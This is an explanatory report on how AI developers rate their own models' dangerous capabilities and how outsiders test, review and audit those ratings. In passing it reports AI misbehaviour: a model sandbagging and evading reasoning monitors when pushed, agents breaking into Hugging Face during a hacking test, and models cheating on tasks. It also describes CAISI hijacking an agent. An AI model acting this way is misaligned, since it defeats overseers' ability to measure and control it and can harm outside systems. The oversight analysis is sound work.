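| Version | April 2025, with a rewrite announced in August 2026 | 3.4, July 2026 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Levels | High, Critical | separate thresholds for each danger, such as CB-1 and CB-2 | tracked, critical |
| Who decides | chief executive, advised by an internal safety group | chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | an internal governance body |
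| What a high level requires | safeguards before release, and at Critical during development too | safeguards that the company defends in its risk reports | a written case that the risk is acceptable, before broad release |

The thresholds are verbal descriptions, like WHO's definition of an international emergency, so someone has to judge whether a model fits them. The duties leave even more to judgement. OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk from a High or Critical model, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient.

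### Ruling a threshold in or out

One successful demonstration can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but to show that it lacks the ability, testers have to be confident that they tried hard enough to find it and that the model performed as well as it could.

OpenAI had demonstrations of the model's abilities when it rated GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, as Critical in cybersecurity. A model qualifies as Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

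OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model, reports that Astra got a perfect score on a public test of 41 flaws in a browser component. OpenAI distrusted that score because Astra might have learned about old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given but broke in using a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

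In a third test, Astra broke into 10 of 22 targets modelled on OpenAI's own kinds of software, compared with one for Sol. OpenAI's security experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. They monitored it for safety and checked the results but weren't allowed to suggest ideas. Astra took control of a computer through the browser and, separately, gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary account.

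Whether success against a handful of targets amounts to "many" critical systems is a matter of judgement, and OpenAI chose the higher rating.

For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI needed evidence that Astra lacked the capability. It gave Astra unpublished laboratory data and asked it to predict results that the researchers had held back. OpenAI also tested a "helpful-only" model, which lacks the usual training to refuse dangerous requests, so that refusals wouldn't lower the scores.

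| Prediction task | Level of concern | Astra | Helpful-only model | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| how mutations change a protein's function | 0.60 or more | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| which bat coronaviruses enter which mammals' cells | 0.75 or more | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| which mutations appear as a virus and bacterial DNA evolve together | 9.40 or less | 13.13 | 12.58 | not given |

OpenAI set these cut-offs after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and calls them preliminary. A cut-off of 0.40 on the first task would have put Astra at the level of concern. The other two scores were much further from their cut-offs, so a small change in the cut-offs wouldn't have reversed the overall finding. But the tasks are only stand-ins for designing a weapon. One uses viruses that infect bacteria, and another uses existing viruses without new mutations.

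Low scores can be hard to interpret. In an older test, which OpenAI has now retired, Astra had to identify which of five proteins would stick to a target, without being told that only one would. Picking one at random would be right 20 per cent of the time, yet Astra scored zero. It may have named several proteins or none, in which case the score is weak evidence about its knowledge of biology. OpenAI also found that some versions of the model had seen a variable name containing "single_true", which indicated how many answers to give.

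Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests, is a more serious problem. In the same system card, OpenAI reports that when testers pushed Astra to sandbag, it could do so without its monitors noticing. OpenAI doesn't report that Astra did this on the biology tests, but a low score is weaker evidence when a model can hide its ability.

When a model does too well on a test for the result to rule out a dangerous capability, developers turn to their staff's judgment. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reported that the model had passed most of the company's automated tests of AI research ability. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to decide that the model hadn't reached the next threshold. None of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

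Employees who use a model every day notice weaknesses that tests miss. But 16 employees is a small sample. If 17 per cent of all staff had disagreed, a random sample of 16 would have been unanimous about one time in 20. A larger survey would fix that, but the respondents still wouldn't be independent, since they all work for the company and many own part of it. Anthropic could get better evidence by also asking researchers elsewhere who have used the model for the same kind of work.

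### High ratings given in doubt

Developers gave the first high ratings before they had proof that their models were that dangerous. On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its third package of safeguards, ASL-3, which it had not required for any earlier model. In one trial, participants drew up plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those using the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic had calculated that the risk would stay acceptable up to 2.8 times, but it thought the result was too close to that limit to rule out that ASL-3 was necessary. It called the decision precautionary and provisional, added filters to block requests about such weapons, and tightened its protection against theft of the model.

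OpenAI did much the same two months later when it launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for users. It treated the system as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

| Date | Model | Rating | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 safeguards | couldn't rule the threshold out |
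| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High in biology and chemistry | precaution |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity | precaution |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | OpenAI judged that it met the definition |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | CB-1 reached, CB-2 not reached | Anthropic's judgement on each threshold |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity, High in AI self-improvement | OpenAI judged that it met both definitions |

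In December 2025, OpenAI was already planning as though its new models could be rated High (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*, Bloomberg). It first applied that rating in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, to GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Again it had no definitive evidence that the model warranted the rating, and said it was being cautious.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained within days that OpenAI had accepted the high rating but released the model without all the safeguards its framework required for that rating. The missing safeguards, the group said, were those against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its users or hiding its abilities. If so, OpenAI might have broken a new California law that requires developers to follow their published frameworks.

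OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only to a model that was rated High in cybersecurity and could also work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex could not work independently for that long, based on indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. It also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

The rule is ambiguous, so a breach is hard to prove, and OpenAI's reading may be what the drafters meant. But OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged the fact its interpretation depended on. Its reading would have been more convincing if it had clarified the rule publicly before the release, because nobody could have suspected it of choosing that reading to suit the model.

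### GPT-6 Astra, from doubt to Critical

OpenAI moved faster with Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for the model. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on tests from the previous few days. It was already pausing any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules.

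Some of the disruption that summer came from a separate incident in July, when OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks afterwards, including some of Astra's, and held back a larger training run until 28 August. It is therefore hard to separate the disruption caused by the incident from that caused by the possible Critical rating.

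On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in its *Path to Astra* (2026). In the same statement, it judged its safeguards good enough for release, and it began the rollout two days later. The Critical rating meant extra work and delayed the launch but didn't prevent it. At first, only a small group of testers had access to Astra's full hacking abilities.

OpenAI had some evidence for its confidence. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did.

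But 8.5 per cent of the trick requests still got past the model, leaving other filters to catch them. Another of OpenAI's main defences is monitoring the written reasoning a model produces before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning, and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers asked it to commit sabotage. On 9 September, after the rollout had begun, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability. OpenAI therefore had better evidence for the rating than for its safeguards holding.

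*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the access limits would block some legitimate work by organisations trying to fix their own security flaws.

### Do developers under-rate their models?

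OpenAI and Anthropic have both announced high hazard levels for their models without proof that the models had reached them. So far, this record doesn't fit the simplest version of the prediction that AI developers would behave like the German banks and rate their own models too low.

Under the expected-cost rule, a developer could have two reasons besides honesty for giving its own model a high rating. The first is that it may already have the required safeguards. Before rating ChatGPT agent High, OpenAI had spent some weeks describing the protections it was building for such models, and it gave similar notice before GPT-5.3-Codex. Once a developer has paid for safeguards, announcing a rating that requires them adds little to K, the cost of attached obligations. The public record would look the same whether a company delayed admitting to a high level until its safeguards were ready or prepared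 them early out of caution.

Astra fits the second description better. OpenAI announced that the model might be Critical when some of its work did not yet meet the new security rules, so it had to pause that work. If it had wanted to wait until the rating would disrupt less of its work, it could have kept testing for another three weeks.

The other explanation is that a high rating can help the developer. A model that might break into well-protected computers is clearly capable, and a company that admits the danger looks responsible. OpenAI's *Safety overview* opens by calling Astra the company's most capable broadly released model and gives the Critical rating in the next sentence. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported the rating alongside the company's claim to have entered the age of artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people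 across most kinds of work.

As with the space agencies, such publicity would offset some of K and make a high rating more likely, though nobody has measured how much it is worth. If a developer exaggerated the danger, much of the burden would fall on customers who lose access to useful features and security teams who have to prepare for a new threat.

A developer's incentive to under-rate a model should be strongest when the next level would require safeguards the developer doesn't yet have. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September 2026, is an example. Rating it at CB-1 probably placed little burden on Anthropic, because the company has had safeguards against help with known weapons since Opus 4. The finding that the model hadn't reached CB-2 mattered more to the company. Critics testing for bias should therefore focus on the levels a developer has ruled out.

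In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reads system cards closely and often criticises them, assesses OpenAI's ratings of its November 2026 models. He doubts that the models deserved a Critical rating in biology but isn't confident that they didn't. He gives OpenAI credit for rating GPT-6.2 Astra as High in AI self-improvement "rather than dodging". No earlier OpenAI release had reached that level. He criticises the precautions, which he doesn't expect to be enough if they were ever badly needed.

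Nobody can yet measure how accurate developers' ratings are overall, because only a few models are near each threshold and there is no count of catastrophes to compare the ratings with. Each developer also uses different tests, so a "High" rating from OpenAI can't be checked against Anthropic's rating of the same model. American regulators, by contrast, could compare several banks' estimates for the same loan. Developers hold the dated record needed to establish under-rating, which would have to include tests they later dropped.

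### Changing the duty instead of the rating

A developer that finds a level's requirements too demanding can loosen them instead of lowering a model's rating. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to be able to stop theft by employees who already had access to the systems that handle its models. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 with a cautious rating, which now carried lighter security requirements.

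OpenAI's first framework, of December 2023, committed the company to stop developing any model that remained Critical after safeguards. The 2025 version lets development continue if the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. The two rules aren't directly comparable, because the first used a model's rating with its safeguards in place. Astra might have passed under either, but under the later rule OpenAI could rate it Critical and still release it. The 2025 version also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without similar safeguards, but OpenAI must first announce the change and confirm that it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk.

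Anthropic made the most disputed change on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its policy. The earlier policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place for a more dangerous model. Now it no longer has to pause on its own if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold, so they hadn't produced the shared alarm that the company had hoped would persuade governments and rivals to act. Governments had been slow to regulate. A company probably couldn't meet the security requirements of the highest levels without help from national security agencies. Anthropic also argued that if it stopped while less careful developers continued, the world could end up less safe. It now separates the steps it will take by itself from those it recommends for the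 whole industry.

The argument about security is convincing, since a company can't keep a promise that depends on help it may never get. The argument about rivals is harder to assess. A careful company that stops may lose its influence over how others behave, but every developer can make that argument, and a pledge to pause is useful only if the company keeps it when pausing puts it at a disadvantage. Google DeepMind accepts part of this reasoning. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, the company says its security measures bring their full benefit only if the industry adopts them widely.

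GovAI's analysts thought that, on balance, honesty about constraints was better than retaining commitments a company wouldn't follow in practice. They added that the effect would depend on how Anthropic applied the new policy and how other companies reacted. Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Both views can be right. If the old pledge was never going to hold, dropping it gave the public a more accurate picture, but people had already acted on that pledge.

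The change may also have made Anthropic's ratings more honest. When a high rating could force the company to stop work, the company had a strong reason to under-rate its models. Removing the pledge removed that reason, but the public lost the guarantee that a high rating would trigger the strongest precaution.

Anthropic sets its own safety goals, publishes them, and reports whether it has met them. In April 2026 it recorded two successes: starting two ambitious research projects and writing an internal report on how data retention could improve its safeguards. Outsiders can more easily see that a project has started than judge whether it made a model safer.

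METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that 8 of 12 companies' policies include conditions for halting development. That count still includes Anthropic, so a reader who wants to know what would stop a company has to check the wording of its latest policy.

OpenAI's next revision could change the levels. In August 2026 it said it was rewriting its framework, much of which dates from 2023, because its models were approaching or crossing the old thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It still used High and Critical in its November ratings. OpenAI has good reasons to revise definitions it wrote before any model came close to meeting them. But if a later model gets a lower rating under new rules, the public may not know whether the model is safer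 or the threshold has moved, as happened at Mammoth Lakes in 1984. OpenAI could prevent that confusion by rating Astra under both versions.

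## Who checks the AI developers' ratings

Outsiders can check the ratings that AI developers give their own models by testing the models, reviewing the developer's risk assessment, auditing the company's conduct, or grading the company as a whole. Only the developer assigns a model's official level, so outsiders can change it only by persuading the developer that it is wrong. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says outside evaluations "supplement" the ones the company runs under its own framework.

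Suppose a developer announces that a new model is below the company's threshold for helping to design biological weapons. A tester gives the model difficult biology tasks and sees how well it does. A reviewer reads the developer's report and judges whether the evidence supports its conclusion. An auditor checks whether staff ran the tests as the report describes, whether they left any out, and whether the promised safeguards are in place. Someone grading the company compares its policies and record with those of its rivals, and may never use the model.

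### Testing by permission

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test OpenAI's models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT agent. CAISI first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but it then got past those protections in about half of its attempts by combining the flaws with a method for hijacking the agent. A successful attacker could have controlled the computers the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites.

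AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. According to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*, OpenAI gave AISI unreleased versions with some protections removed and let it see the models' step-by-step reasoning. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI responded with engineering changes and some retraining.

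These tests made the products safer without changing their ratings. Government testers don't depend on fees from developers, so they have little to lose by reporting bad results, but they need the developer's permission to see an unreleased model. Most of these details come from OpenAI's own account.

METR, the American non-profit, takes no payment for its evaluations, although OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it free access to their models. METR lists 15 model evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026 and carried out 12 of them in partnership with the developers. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download.

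METR has disclosed that early access and free computing give it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. It also shares a research centre with some of the companies' staff, and some of its evaluators have close friends or relatives who work for the companies. Robin Bloomfield, a British safety consultant, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have usually met during their careers. METR now has a conflict-of-interest policy, under which it weighs an evaluator's skills against possible bias.

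Evaluators also complain that they get too little time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to five working days with GPT-6 Astra before its release but got four, and it reduced the scope of its assessment. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, they often need at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal requirements would change this.

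Even an unpaid evaluator may have to share control of what it publishes. Under METR's agreement for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic could review and edit the evaluation summary, and METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The evaluation focused on whether the model could speed up AI research. The summary doesn't cover whether the model follows its intended goals, so it can't support a general claim that the model is safe.

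### Reviewing the developer's evidence

METR also reviews developers' own risk assessments. In 2026 it ran two risk assessment exercises, one in February and March and another from August to October. It has since proposed that developers let it study three subjects in more depth:

- internal incidents, and whether training might hide signs of worse behaviour;
- whether AI agents working inside the company could do serious harm without anyone catching them;
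- how much AI is speeding up the company's own research.

An outsider can't investigate any of these by sending questions to a released model. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated what had happened. METR told CNBC (2026) that it took no payment from OpenAI for this. The investigators initially had two days on site, and later visits brought the total to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

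The three investigators had so much material that they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work often left out key details or was wrong. The investigators' six days of work still gave the public an account of the attack that OpenAI hadn't written alone, but they can't have checked most of the records themselves.

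### When two parties measure the same model

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has compared scores reported by developers with its own. The comparison used GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, and eight models released between 2023 and 2025, each from a different developer.

| Model | Reported score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
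| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences between the developers' scores and Epoch's is statistically significant. Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch used one from an outside evaluator that the company had endorsed. Six of the other seven developers reported a higher score than Epoch measured, and the seven reported scores were 1.1 points higher on average. That could easily be chance, since Epoch's scores have standard errors of 2 to 3 points. For the same reason, Epoch's test could detect an exaggerated score for a single model only if the gap were at least roughly 4 to 6 points.

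GPQA measures scientific knowledge, not danger, and developers want high scores on it. A developer that wanted to avoid extra safeguards would want low scores on a test of weapons knowledge. Anyone with access to a released model can also repeat GPQA and expose an inflated score, whereas developers often keep their tests for dangerous abilities private. Epoch's result therefore shows that developers report accurately when others can check their scores, but it is weak evidence of how accurately they report scores that only they can produce.

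Outside measurements also depend on the measurer's choices. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

How evaluators count cheating can change the result, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a model tries a 50-hour task ten times, succeeding honestly four times, failing three times and cheating three times. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 57 per cent if the evaluator leaves those attempts out, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. The task is beyond the model's 50 per cent horizon under the strictest rule and within it under the other two.

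None of these rules is obviously right, because cheating doesn't show whether a model can do the task. METR had no product to protect, yet its highest figure was more than 20 times its lowest. It reported all three figures, so readers could see how much the result depended on the scoring rule. A developer with a safety threshold of 40 hours could have put Sol above or below it by choosing which figure to use.

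### Grading the company

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades AI companies twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and from a survey that five of the companies completed. Each expert gave a grade in each area, and the institute averaged the grades into a score out of 4.3.

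| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 |

These grades assess a company's safety practices, while a developer's own levels rate how dangerous a model is. A company with excellent safeguards could therefore get an A while releasing a model rated Critical. As with hazard ratings, a small difference in score near a boundary can change the grade. OpenAI's score was only 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for another C+, so its lower grade doesn't by itself show a clear decline.

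The institute loses nothing by giving a harsh grade and needs no company's permission to publish one, so it is freer than METR or AISI to criticise. But it mostly sees what companies choose to disclose. It also isn't neutral on every indicator, since a company gets credit, for example, for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 public statement on superintelligence. The experts could weight the indicators as they wished, and their individual grades are confidential, so a company's overall grade is hard to reconstruct.

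The index's written recommendations may be more useful than its letter grades. One is that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to overrule its internal Safety Advisory Group. Another is that Google DeepMind make clear who can stop a release without the executives' agreement. Both concern who controls the rating, which testing the model can't reveal.

### Accenture at Anthropic

After a summer of incidents with AI agents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to bring independent evaluators into the company with the same kind of access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. In principle, these embedded evaluators could watch training, talk to staff and investigate problems that outside testers would never hear about.

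Anthropic chose and pays the consulting firm Accenture as its first assessor, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. The two companies already had a joint business group, set up in December 2025 to encourage other firms to adopt Anthropic's products. Accenture could therefore lose that business as well as the assessment contract if it reported something that badly damaged Anthropic.

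A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded assessors shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. When NPR asked about the conflict of interest, Accenture pointed to the two companies' press releases, which didn't mention it, and Anthropic didn't respond.

Anthropic has been more open about the payment. It said the work was too urgent to wait for a better funding system, and that the money should eventually come from governments or a pooled fund. It also acknowledged that nobody had set standards for what embedded assessors should see or how they should report it. Anthropic is discussing trials with METR and other non-profits, which would cover their own costs.

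With a pooled fund, Anthropic would no longer pay its assessor directly, but it would still choose the assessor. In the Gujarat experiment, plants neither paid their auditors directly nor chose them.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had signed agreements with Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire and METR. Apollo Research tests whether models scheme against the people who control them. Transluce is a non-profit that studies how models behave, and Goodfire analyses models' inner workings.

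| Assessor | What it examines | What it may publish | Payment and other ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | whether models secretly work against their developer's intentions, and whether anyone would notice | two reports, after OpenAI has requested redactions | earlier joint research with OpenAI |
| Goodfire | training runs, using its own software | general findings, with OpenAI's researchers as the main audience | OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for over $5 billion |
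| METR | misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest training run of its kind | findings, after redactions | takes no payment |
| Transluce | the quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | a report on released models only, after redactions | takes no payment, but OpenAI supplies computing, devices and desks |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read their unedited reasoning. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

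Transluce controls the wording of its report but can't publish results about internal-only models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full version. If Transluce found that an internal-only model was more dangerous than OpenAI believed, it could tell the committee but not the public. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team can examine relevant code, data and training records, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can withhold material for technical or security reasons or to protect its intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it is unfavourable.

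Interviews are more restricted. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If an engineer tells Apollo that the company dropped a test after a bad result, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it from other evidence. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but readers would not learn what was left out.

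Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's Slack messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for such assessments, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said they were getting "deep access" to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

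OpenAI's answer is reasonable for a first trial, and the company has given outsiders access they rarely had before. But the published terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on OpenAI and METR agreeing on its scope.

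In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the four trials and thinks OpenAI chose good partners, though he thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. He also notes that none of the trials will check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments, which is the most important objection for hazard ratings. The trials cover testing and parts of the developer's evidence, but they don't audit how OpenAI decided that a model was High or Critical, or whether it put the required safeguards in place.

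### The October dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in October 2026, while it was negotiating with the assessors. It said they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed over how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for those investigating the Hugging Face attack.

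Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones. He also described outside auditors bargaining for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised publicly. OpenAI disputed the two men's account. It said it was committed to embedded assessors and was finalising contracts with them. It announced the contracts the following month.

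Both accounts could be partly true. An employee who told an evaluator more than OpenAI had approved might have broken a confidentiality rule while trying to help an authorised investigation. OpenAI hasn't published evidence that would let outsiders judge whether it applied its rules fairly. Whatever their reason, the dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking frankly to assessors. An assessor who depends on approved interviews would struggle to tell whether people were holding back.

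### How much an audit can establish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of developers. The levels rate the audit, so a higher level means that readers can rely more on the audit's conclusion, whether or not it favors the company.

| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | usually a few weeks, with access to several versions of a model and a few internal documents | dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in documents | deliberate concealment, or practice that differs from the documents |
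| 2, moderate | months, with partial access to the model's internals, plus decision records and staff interviews | careless safety work and selective reporting of favourable tests | undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | several years, with full access to models and authority to examine anything | most concealment, including major hidden training runs | deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
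| 4, very high | continuous, with hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams | deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | evasion methods unknown to the system's designers |

By a very uncertain estimate, a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that auditors could already carry out level 1 audits and might be able to carry out level 2 audits by mid-2026. They thought level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon. They recommend level 1 for advanced AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

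OpenAI's trials probably fall between levels 1 and 2. Apollo had four months and access to training records, which resembles level 2, but a level 2 auditor would also see how the company made its decisions and interview staff from several departments. An auditor checking whether a company had rated its hazards too low would need at least level 2, the lowest level at which Brundage and colleagues expect an audit to catch selective reporting. Even a level 2 audit relies on the company not actively deceiving the auditor.

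The requirements for independence also become stricter with each level. A level 1 auditor discloses conflicts of interest. At level 2, auditors should have several sources of income and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. At level 3, someone other than the audited company must pay. Anthropic's payment to Accenture would therefore be unacceptable at level 3, however much access Accenture had.

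Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could benefit if more developers commissioned audits. This is a reason for caution about the case for a larger auditing industry. It matters less for the four levels, since the paper openly describes what today's audits would miss.

### Who would appoint the checker

Governments could give evaluators rights that they now have to negotiate. So far, most government measures leave developers a lot of choice. The European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but, according to NPR, doesn't require it.

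The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is also voluntary. Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia agreed to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator that each company chooses. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented its November assessments as supporting this commitment. A company can therefore apparently make progress on the accord through assessments whose scope it must approve.

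California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws that September. One creates a framework for "independent verification organisations", private bodies that check whether AI companies meet safety criteria. The other sets up a state register of AI auditors. Anthropic had supported both bills in August, and OpenAI endorsed them on the day of the signing. Connecticut and Virginia have also taken steps towards using independent verification organisations.

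A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would establish licensed verifiers nationwide. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives in July 2026. The verifiers would judge whether a developer's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. OpenAI has told one of the bill's sponsors that it supports this part.

In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) defend the bill. They point out that the public learned of that summer's hacking incidents because the companies chose to disclose them. Freedman runs Fathom, a non-profit that helped draft the bill. He says that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on large AI companies for income might begin "rubber-stamping" the companies' work.

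The argument about disclosure is strong, since nobody outside Anthropic seems to have known about its models' break-ins before the company reported them. Their comparison with aviation is weaker. They write that Boeing wouldn't be the only one to decide whether an aircraft with a structural problem was ready to fly. The FAA formally had a say over the 737 MAX too, but it didn't know enough about MCAS to use its authority well. A licensed verifier would need a legal right to internal records, or it could end up in the same position.

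A licence also doesn't stop a company from choosing a lenient verifier, since Gujarat's lenient auditors were certified. Freedman and Hadfield hope the bill will create a market for verification. If developers choose and pay their own verifiers, the government would have to check the verifiers' work or assign verifiers itself. Brundage and colleagues recommend a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation.

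The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, has also opened an inquiry into AI developers. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. In a lawsuit, a judge can order OpenAI to produce documents that its agreement with Transluce allows it to withhold.
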